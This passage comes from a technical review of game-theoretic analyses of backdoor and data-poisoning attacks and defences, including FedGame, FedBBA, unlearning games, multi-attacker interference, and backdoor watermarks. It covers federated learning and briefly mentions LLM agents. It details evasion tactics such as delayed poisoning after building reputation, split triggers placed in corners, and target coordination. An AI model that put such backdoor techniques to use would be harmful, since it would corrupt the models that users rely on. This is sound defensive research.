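By the same measure, an unattacked model has an ASR of 8.4%, probably because some test images truly belong to the target class, as in the 2024 backdoor game. FedGame therefore removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. It also lowered accuracy by six to eight percentage points from the unattacked model's 81.1%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since excluding six clients also excludes their clean data. On MNIST, the loss was about one point or less.

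The defence also withstood the adaptive attacks that Jia and colleagues tried. When the attacker replaced clean examples with poisoned ones instead of adding them, the ASR was 9.7% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker optimised the trigger's pattern, the ASR was 12.4%. With a deliberately poor reconstruction of the trigger, it was 13.2%, so a rough copy seems to be enough for the server to separate honest clients from compromised ones.

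### Later evidence

FedGame's approach has fared worse against later attacks. In *DBA-DFL*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied federated learning without a server, where clients exchange models with their neighbours. They had each client run FedGame separately. Their new attack succeeded 78% to 81% of the time against FedGame, compared with 80% to 83% without a defence. The test falls outside FedGame's design, because a client in a ring receives models from only two neighbours and cannot compare many.

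Lian and colleagues found a more direct weakness by placing the pieces of a split trigger in the corners of the image, instead of close together as in the original DBA, and then using Neural Cleanse to repair the finished models. After the repair, the corner version's ASR was 23 percentage points higher than an undivided trigger's. Models trained on pieces also responded to their best single piece at a median of 86% of their full ASR, so a defence that looks for one trigger may be looking for the wrong thing. FedGame uses Neural Cleanse by default and checks every client against one reconstructed trigger. It did well against the original layout, and the corner layout would be a good next test.

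The same experiments suggest that the attacker's most important choice is how many clients to compromise. Adding compromised clients raised the ASR by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the configuration, while splitting the trigger among the same number of clients changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points. FedGame leaves this choice out of the game by fixing the number of compromised clients, so the attacker chooses only what they do.

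The standard for an adaptive attacker has risen as well. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) assumes an attacker with full information and breaks existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes with only one. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark, finds hidden failures in leading defences when clients participate in realistic patterns and triggers adapt. Jia and colleagues' 2023 results show that the method beat the attacks of its time, but they don't show how it would perform against these attacks.

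### FedBBA: adding a reputation

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, keep a record of each client's behaviour. In every round of their method, FedBBA, the server looks for unusual updates with projection pursuit analysis, which searches for a direction in which the updates have extreme outliers. It groups the resulting scores, lowers the reputation of suspicious clients by a fixed fraction and raises that of the others. (By the printed formula, erratic updates improve a client's reputation, which is presumably the reverse of what Wehbi and colleagues intended.)

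Their game replaces the outlier score with a simple formula. Client i gets a weight proportional to

R_i + θ − λ·ρ_i

where R_i is its reputation, ρ_i is the share of its data that it poisons, θ is a constant and λ is the server's sensitivity to suspicious updates. The attacker chooses the ratios and the server chooses λ. The attacker's payoff is the sum of weight times poisoning ratio over the compromised clients, and the game is zero-sum.

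A client's exact weight also depends on everyone else's, because the weights must add up to 1. Wehbi and colleagues avoid this complication by dividing by a constant C. Each compromised client then contributes

(1/C) · [(R + θ)·ρ − λ·ρ²]

The first part grows with the amount of poison. The second grows faster and eventually outweighs it, because the more a client poisons, the less the server listens. The expression is largest where its slope, (R + θ) − 2λρ, is zero:

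ρ = (R + θ) / (2λ), or 1 if this is greater than 1

With R = 0.5, θ = 0.4 and λ = 1, the attacker's best poisoning ratio is 0.45, which gives a payoff of 0.2025/C. Poisoning everything would give the client a weight of −0.1/C, so the server would subtract the client's update.

When a compromised client's best poisoning ratio is below 1, using that ratio gives it half the weight of an honest client with the same reputation. A higher λ makes it poison less but does not change its weight. If 30% of clients are compromised and all reputations are 0.5, the attacker has about 18% of the total weight and poisons nearly half of the data behind it, which is more than many backdoors need. Reputation helps the defender more. If the compromised clients fall to a reputation of 0 and the honest ones rise to 1, the attacker's share drops to about 6% and its best ratio to 0.2.

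Solving the game one round at a time leaves out the benefit of waiting to attack, because the formula for the best poisoning ratio counts only the current round. A compromised client that behaves honestly until its reputation reaches 1 can then poison 70% of its data for a payoff of 0.49/C, about 2.4 times the payoff at a reputation of 0.5. The effects of late attacks can also fade less.

### Why the server always chooses the highest sensitivity

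In the simplified payoff, λ appears only in the term −λρ². Raising it therefore lowers the attacker's payoff at every ratio above zero, so the server's dominant strategy is to choose the highest value allowed. Wehbi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, but the dominant strategy leaves little to solve. The important decision is how high λ may go, and they set that maximum by hand, using 1 in their experiments.

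They warn that a high sensitivity can penalise honest clients by mistake, but this does not affect the payoff, which sums only the poison from compromised clients. The weight formula cannot represent the mistake either, since an honest client has a ratio of 0 and λ does not affect its score. The 2024 game has a similar flaw, because its defender can ruin a model without a penalty. FedGame's objective at least counts honest clients' scores, and in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* the defender acts only when the benefit exceeds the cost.

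A charge for false alarms would give the server a real choice. Suppose that a sensitivity of λ costs it hλ/C in lost honest data. Against one compromised client playing its best ratio, the server's total loss is

(1/C) · [(R + θ)² / (4λ) + hλ]

which is smallest at λ = (R + θ) / (2√h). With R + θ = 0.9 and h = 0.36, the server should choose a sensitivity of 0.75, and the client then poisons 60% of its data. To use such a formula, someone would have to measure h by running the detector on honest clients with unusual data.

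### How well FedBBA works

Wehbi and colleagues tested FedBBA on German and Belgian traffic signs. They used 300 clients, up to 30% of them malicious, and 40 clients took part in each of 100 rounds. They compared FedBBA with RDFL and RoPE, two defences that also look for unusual updates. The tests covered three types of attack. In the first, one trigger leads to one wrong answer. In the second, different strengths of a trigger lead to different wrong answers. In the third, several triggers must appear together.

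| Attack | Signs | FedBBA ASR | RDFL ASR | RoPE ASR | FedBBA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, one answer | German | 10.8% | 42.4% | 55.8% | 96.8% |
| One trigger, one answer | Belgian | 1.1% | 53.5% | 56.7% | 94.6% |
| Several strengths | German | 5.8% | 67.0% | 76.4% | 95.4% |
| Several strengths | Belgian | 4.9% | 56.1% | 49.0% | 98.1% |
| Several triggers | German | 11.0% | 75.6% | 59.8% | 96.1% |
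| Several triggers | Belgian | 1.8% | 31.9% | 23.8% | 95.1% |

FedBBA held the attack success rate (ASR) to about 1.1% to 11%, compared with about 23% to 76% for the other two defences, and its accuracy was about 95% to 98%. Without a defence, the ASR reached 100% in every case.

Another test makes these figures look less reliable. The reputation score combines a client's past behaviour with the variation in its updates, and Wehbi and colleagues varied the weight given to past behaviour. On the German signs, the ASR was 33% at a weight of 0.4, 16% at 0.5, 22% at 0.6, 41% at 0.7 and 21% at 0.8. They chose 0.5 because it did best. A real effect of the weight would be unlikely to rise and fall like this, so chance probably plays a large part. At 41%, FedBBA would be no better than RDFL in the first row of the table.

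The attackers in these experiments set their poisoning ratio using the game's formula. An attacker who searched for the ratio with the highest ASR would be a harder test. Wehbi and colleagues cite FedGame but do not compare FedBBA with it.

### Removing the backdoor after training

Ding and Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Strategic Machine Unlearning in Backdoor Mitigation*, instead use rounds to study how a defender could repair a model that already has a backdoor. The defender uses machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch.

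The defender removes 50 examples in each of ten rounds. To choose them, it estimates how much the backdoor would weaken if each example had never been in the training data. The estimate combines the example's effect on the model's parameters with the parameters' effect on triggered test inputs. The defender therefore needs to have inputs with the trigger and know the target class, information that someone who has just discovered a problem may not have. It also adjusts its choices after each round according to how well they worked.

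The defender plays against a simulated "virtual attacker" that tries to keep the backdoor working. The defender is rewarded for a low attack success rate (ASR) and high accuracy, while the attacker is rewarded for a high ASR, minus a penalty for maintaining the backdoor, so the payoffs do not sum to zero.

Ding and Liu call this a repeated game, but they use it as a training procedure and do not solve it for equilibrium strategies or a value. Their theorem concerns regret, which is how much worse a player has done than with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, where neither would gain by committing in advance to one fixed option. This condition is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, and the theorem describes play over the long run, whereas ten rounds is few. The closest they come to playing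 the game is a test in which the defence and an adapting attacker take turns three times.

On CIFAR-10, with a small white square as the trigger, the reported ASR fell from 92.3% to 1.7%, and accuracy was 95.3%. Across the three image datasets tested, the ASR ended below 2%. The game-theoretic part of the method, adjusting the choices from round to round, helped modestly. Without it, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 3.0%.

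Unlearning alone seems unlikely to explain the drop in attack success rate (ASR). The attacker poisoned 2,500 of the 50,000 training images (5%), and the ASR had already fallen to 1.9% after three rounds, when the defender had removed at most 150 of them. Unlearning is supposed to imitate a model trained from scratch on the remaining data, but that model would still have seen at least 2,350 images with the white square and would almost certainly have learned the backdoor. Ding and Liu suggest that a few influential examples account for most of the backdoor, which seems doubtful because all the poisoned images have the same square in the same corner.

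Their own control experiment supports this. Removing 500 examples at random, of which only about 25 would be poisoned, lowered the ASR to 7.5%. Random removal achieved about 94% of the reduction, so most of it must come from something other than the choice of examples.

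## Games in which the two sides' payoffs do not cancel

The time and money each side spends do not fit the zero-sum form, because the other side does not gain them. For example, an attacker who spends a month breaking into other people's computers does not give the defender an extra month. Payoffs also do not cancel when several attackers get in each other's way, or when both sides want the model to keep working.

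### An attacker who can stay away

The attacker in Kallas and colleagues' games always attacks, because attacking carries no penalty and the grid of settings does not include zero. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, by Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), starts with the attacker's decision whether to attack.

In this setting, cars broadcast safety messages about their position, speed and acceleration, and use federated learning to train a classifier that separates honest messages from falsified ones. The attacker controls some of the cars. On each of these, it overwrites the most informative features of a tenth of the honest training messages with extreme values typical of falsified messages, but keeps the label "benign". The classifier learns to accept those values, so falsified messages that contain them later pass as honest.

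This attack blurs the boundary between the two classes instead of teaching the model a trigger, so it is clean-label poisoning but not quite a backdoor. Like a backdoor, it barely changes accuracy on unaltered messages. The defender scores messages labelled benign on five signs of tampering, relabels the most suspicious as malicious and may discard others.

The game has four parameters. The attack succeeds with probability r_A if the defender does nothing and r_D if the defender acts. Attacking costs c_A and defending costs c_D. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

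| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −r_D − c_D, r_D − c_A | −c_D, 0 |
| Do not defend | −r_A, r_A − c_A | 0, 0 |

All four numbers are on the same scale, so c_A = 0.5 means an attack costs half as much as a guaranteed success is worth. Sagduyu and colleagues measure the success rates but do not fix the costs. Their result therefore describes what happens at each combination of costs.

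### The four outcomes

Attacking a defended system pays if c_A is below r_D, and attacking an undefended one pays if c_A is below r_A. Against a certain attack, defending saves r_A − r_D and is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If no attack is coming, defending wastes c_D. Apart from ties, these comparisons leave four possibilities:

| Outcome | c_A | c_D | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
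|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence | below r_D | below r_A − r_D | r_D − c_A | −r_D − c_D |
| Attack, no defence | below r_A | above r_A − r_D | r_A − c_A | −r_A |
| Neither | above r_A | any | 0 | 0 |
| Both randomize | between r_D and r_A | below r_A − r_D | 0 | −c_D · r_A / (r_A − r_D) |

In the last case, attacking pays only if the defender is not defending, and defending pays only if an attack is coming. No pair of fixed choices is stable. Let p_A be the probability of an attack. The defender expects −p_A·r_D − c_D from defending and −p_A·r_A from doing nothing. These are equal when

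p_A = c_D / (r_A − r_D)

If the defender defends with probability p_D, an attack earns p_D·r_D + (1 − p_D)·r_A − c_A on average, while staying away earns 0. These are equal when

p_D = (r_A − c_A) / (r_A − r_D)

Take invented values of r_A = 0.8, r_D = 0.2, c_A = 0.5 and c_D = 0.3:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −0.5, −0.3 | −0.3, 0 |
| Do not defend | −0.8, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

Both probabilities are 0.5. The attacker earns 0 on average and the defender −0.4.

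### What deters an attack

The simplest way to deter the attacker is to raise the attack cost c_A above 0.8, the most an attack could earn. If c_A rises only from 0.5 to 0.7, the attacker still attacks half the time, because p_A does not depend on c_A. The defender defends less often, one time in six, and still gets −0.4.

A less burdensome defence does reduce attacks. If c_D falls from 0.3 to 0.06, the probability of an attack drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and the defender's average loss drops from 0.4 to 0.08. If the attacker then struck with probability above 0.1, the defender would always defend.

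The defender could do better still by publicly committing to defend 51% of the time. If the commitment is credible, an attack earns slightly less than 0, so the attacker does not attack, and the defender pays only about 0.15 for the defence. The commitment must be binding, because a defender who expects no attack would rather save the money. In a zero-sum game, such a commitment gives the defender no advantage.

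The 2024 game cannot represent this kind of deterrence. The attacker's payoff is never below 0, so no defence can make attacking worse than not attacking.

Sagduyu and colleagues conclude that a larger gap between r_A and r_D moves the system towards no attack. This is true if the gap grows because the defence has improved. In their experiments, however, the gap also grows because r_A rises with the number of compromised cars, and then fewer combinations of costs deter the attacker.

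### The guarantee that the defender loses

In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy keeps the average loss from exceeding its equilibrium value, whatever the attacker does. In the car game, the loss can exceed that value. A defender who defends half the time loses 0.4 on average if the attacker attacks half the time, but 0.65 if the attacker always attacks. The attacker loses nothing by always attacking, since attacking and staying away both earn 0 against this defender.

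Always defending limits the loss to 0.5, so a cautious defender might prefer it to the equilibrium strategy. In the zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategy also minimized the defender's worst-case loss.

The equilibrium is still easy to compute here, because each player's cost depends only on that player's own action. Adding c_D to the attacker's payoff whenever the defender defends, and c_A to the defender's payoff whenever the attacker attacks, makes the payoffs cancel. Neither player controls the amount added to their own payoff, so it cannot change which of their options is better. The linear programme therefore finds the same probabilities of 0.5. The altered game has a value of 0.15, but neither side earns that amount in the original game.

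### Several attackers poisoning the same data

Adding attackers changes the game more deeply. Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, asked what happens when independent attackers poison one shared training set. Each attacker had a trigger of randomly placed coloured pixels. The defender trained ResNet-18 on the pooled data. The table shows the attackers' average ASR:

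| Attackers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 45.0% | 15.5% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 45.4% | 22.3% | 12.7% | 9.3% |

Datta and colleagues call this "backfiring". They also let the attackers raise their poisoning rates. When one of five attackers on MNIST doubled its rate from 0.2 to 0.4, its ASR rose from 13% to 98%. When all five raised their rates to 0.9, each ended up with an ASR of about 3%, lower than before the escalation.

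Some of the decline comes from the experiment's design. The attackers jointly supplied 60% of the data, however many there were, and by default each poisoned a fifth of its share. A lone attacker therefore poisoned 12% of the pool, while each of 100 attackers poisoned 0.12%. In the federated experiments of Lian and colleagues, extra attackers strengthened the backdoor, but they shared one goal and added more poisoned data. In one setting, a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 percentage points of the result for four attackers.

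The 2021 results are also unstable. With four attackers on CIFAR-10, all targeting the class "bird" at a poisoning rate of 0.2, the attack success rate was 12–14% in one experiment and 45–53% in another. The random triggers may explain the difference.

### The attackers' payoffs

Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, wrote the payoffs down. With N attackers,

attacker i's payoff = ASR_i

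defender's payoff = 1 − (ASR_1 + … + ASR_N) / N

With one attacker, the two payoffs always add up to 1, which is strategically equivalent to adding up to 0. With several attackers, the defender's payoff and the attackers' average payoff still add up to 1. The defender and the attackers as a group therefore remain in total conflict, but the game is no longer zero-sum because the attackers also compete with each other.

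On four image datasets, a single attacker had an attack success rate (ASR) between 90% and 100%. With 100 attackers, the average ASR was 27.5% on MNIST and about 12% on the other three, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Datta and Shadbolt argue that as the number of attackers grows, the network's label for a triggered image becomes essentially random. Training keeps a change to the network only if it lowers the total error, and a change that helps one attacker's trigger work can raise the error on another's.

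This is worse for the defender than the payoff suggests. With 100 attackers, the model classified only 10–16% of triggered images correctly. That would satisfy an attacker who just wants a stop sign to be misread, but the defender's payoff counts only answers that match the attacker's chosen target.

The attackers did far better when they chose the same target class. With five attackers and large triggers, the average attack success rate was 94% when they all chose the same class and 7% when each chose a different one. A defence that trains the model on the defender's own triggered images, with correct labels, lowered the rate to 27% when the attackers shared a target but raised it to 15% when their targets differed.

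Datta and Shadbolt report a Nash equilibrium in which the attackers average 20.3%. This is the mean of the results for the three arrangements of targets they tested against this defence (15.4%, 18.1% and 27.4%). It therefore seems to describe attackers who pick an arrangement at random, whereas establishing a Nash equilibrium requires checking that no attacker could gain by switching.

### Later tests of the interference

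Later experiments show that independent backdoors can coexist. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) put ten different types of trigger into CIFAR-10 at once and averaged the results over four network designs. With each trigger in 1% of the images, the average ASR was 98.5% when all triggers had the same target and 86.4% when the targets were random. At 0.02%, or about ten images per trigger, the averages fell to 33% and 23%. The researchers attribute this fall to some triggers being weak, not to interference.

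These backdoors may have survived, while those of 2021 did not, because their triggers were more varied. Two patterns of random pixels resemble each other more than a faint sinusoid resembles a warped image, so it is harder for the network to assign different answers to the two random patterns.

Timing also matters. When the same researchers planted the ten triggers in sequence, later ones erased earlier ones. The ASR of a one-pixel trigger fell from 92% to 41% after they planted the next trigger, and to 2% after they planted another. Occasionally a later trigger revived an earlier one that resembled it.

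Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, found the same contrast with eight attackers, each with its own trigger and target:

| Dataset | One attacker, many rounds | Eight attackers, many rounds | Eight attackers, one round each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 84.8% | 27.8% |
| MNIST | 97.2% | 84.8% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 76.8% | 0.9% |
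| Tiny-ImageNet | 94.3% | 0.02% | 12.4% |

The last column shows results for attackers who took turns ten rounds apart. Each attacker's success rate reached nearly 100% in its own round and had usually fallen to almost zero by the next attacker's turn. On Tiny-ImageNet, the last attacker kept a success rate of 99.3% and the other seven fell to zero, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs was only 0.5%, too low for anyone to use it.

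Whether backdoors clash seems to depend on whether they share a target. *Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied three independent attackers with different targets. With two older attack methods on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was about 32%, and roughly 90 percentage points separated the most and least successful attacker, so one attacker usually succeeded and the other two rarely did. The network represents all the triggered images similarly, outside every normal class, and it cannot map that one region to three different targets. *Coward* (2025) reports that backdoors planted in sequence tend to coexist if they share a target and to collide if they do not. The clash can be avoided, however. With two newer methods in *Infighting in the Dark*, the average ASR across all three attackers was above 99%.

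### Using interference as a defence

Datta and colleagues turned the interference into a defence by adding fake attackers. The defender puts invented triggers on some of its own images but keeps the correct labels. Against a single attacker on MNIST, this lowered the ASR from 96.3% to 2.0%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 96.1% to 82.6%. Because the labels are correct, the defence probably works more by teaching the network to ignore scattered pixels than by crowding out the real trigger.

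Their second defence trains a separate model for each contributor, leaving out that contributor's data, and uses it to answer that contributor's queries. The attack success rate was 2.4% and the accuracy was 90.1%. The defender has to know which contributor sent each query, and two attackers who share a trigger can defeat the defence.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a related idea to language-model agents. A defender who does not know the attacker's triggers plants their own backdoor and then removes it. This removed the attacker's backdoors in 19 of 21 tests where the attacker had planted several together, which makes them more persistent.

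### Which equilibrium to expect

Since attackers gain from sharing a target, they may face the same problem as the two friends choosing between football and the theatre. Suppose that one attacker wants triggered images classified as A and another wants B. If both choose the same class, each has an ASR of 0.9, and otherwise 0.1. Success with the other attacker's preferred class is worth half as much. With these invented numbers, the payoffs are:

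| | Second attacker chooses A | Second attacker chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker chooses A | 0.9, 0.45 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| First attacker chooses B | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.9 |

The game again has three equilibria: both attackers choose A, both choose B, or each picks its own favourite with probability 0.71, in which case they make the same choice 41% of the time. The average ASR is 0.9 in the first two and about 0.43 in the third, so the defender has no single value to plan for.

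The game is also too large for anyone to compute every payoff by training networks. If 100 attackers each choose among ten targets, there are 10^100 combinations, before counting different poisoning ratios. Datta and Shadbolt sampled a few arrangements, which is enough to show how success changes but not to establish an equilibrium.

### An owner who plants the trigger

A model's owner can also use a backdoor as a watermark. The owner trains the model to give secret answers to certain trigger images, and if someone steals the model, the owner can use those answers to prove where it came from. Here the defender plants the backdoor and the attacker tries to disable it.

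*A Game Between the Defender and the Attacker* (Huang and Wu, 2025) models this contest and cites the 2024 backdoor game among its starting points. The owner chooses α, the proportion of trigger images used in training, and the thief chooses β, the intensity of the attack on the watermark. Both want the model to remain good at its ordinary task, because a ruined model has no commercial value, so Huang and Wu call the game partly cooperative.

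A number r between 0 and 1 describes how well the model withstands the attack. (They define r as the drop in performance, but their formulas treat a high r as good for the owner.) The owner's success is

S = (1 − β)(1 − λα) + β·r

where λ measures how much the watermark itself lowers performance. The thief's success is 1 − r. With G for the gain from success, L for the loss from failure and O for the running cost, the payoffs are

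owner: S·G − (1 − S + k(α + β))·L − α·O − fixed cost

thief: (1 − r)·G − (r + k(α + β))·L − β·O − fixed cost

Each side has its own G, L and O. The term k(α + β) is the damage to the model's ordinary performance, which hurts both sides. Because the term is a sum, each side can reduce only its own part of the damage, so the shared interest affects its choice of strategy just as another penalty on its own actions would.

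To solve the game, Huang and Wu reduce it to two watermarks and two attacks, and assume that O equals k·G for each player. The equilibrium probabilities then don't depend on G or L. The thief gains from the harsher attack only if it lowers r by more than k times the difference in intensity. The owner mixes between the two watermarks only if this condition holds for one of them and not the other.

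An invented case shows the calculation. Let k = 0.5 and λ = 0.2. The light watermark has α = 0.05 and the heavy one 0.25, while the gentle attack has β = 0.2 and the harsh one 0.8. The table gives r:

| | Gentle attack | Harsh attack |
|---|---|---|
| Light watermark | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Heavy watermark | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The harsh attack is worthwhile only if it lowers r by more than 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. It lowers r by 0.5 against the light watermark and by 0.1 against the heavy one. If the owner uses the light watermark with probability q, the thief is indifferent when 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.3, so q = 0.5. Similarly, the owner is indifferent when the thief uses the gentle attack with probability 0.67.

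Huang and Wu analyse only the condition on the owner's probability, because the thief's formula has too many parameters, but an equilibrium in which both sides mix also requires the condition on the thief's probability. Their reason for keeping two options is also weak. They argue that the owner prefers the strongest effective watermark and the thief the weakest effective attack, whatever the other does, which would leave each side with one option. They ran no experiments, so nobody knows whether real watermarks and attacks produce values of r at which both sides would mix.

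The game is harder to solve when each side has more options. The trick that made the car game zero-sum does not work in general, because β multiplies r in the owner's success but not in the thief's. A straightforward search checks every set of options that each side might mix, and with 14 options each there are about 268 million pairs of sets. Better methods avoid checking them all, but none is as simple as the linear programme.

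The owner also loses the worst-case guarantee. If G and L are both 1 and fixed costs are zero, the owner earns about 0.40 at the equilibrium in the example. A thief who always attacks harshly would lower that to −0.16, whereas an owner who always used the heavy watermark would never get less than 0.09. An owner who may need the watermark for only one court case therefore has good reason to choose the heavy one.
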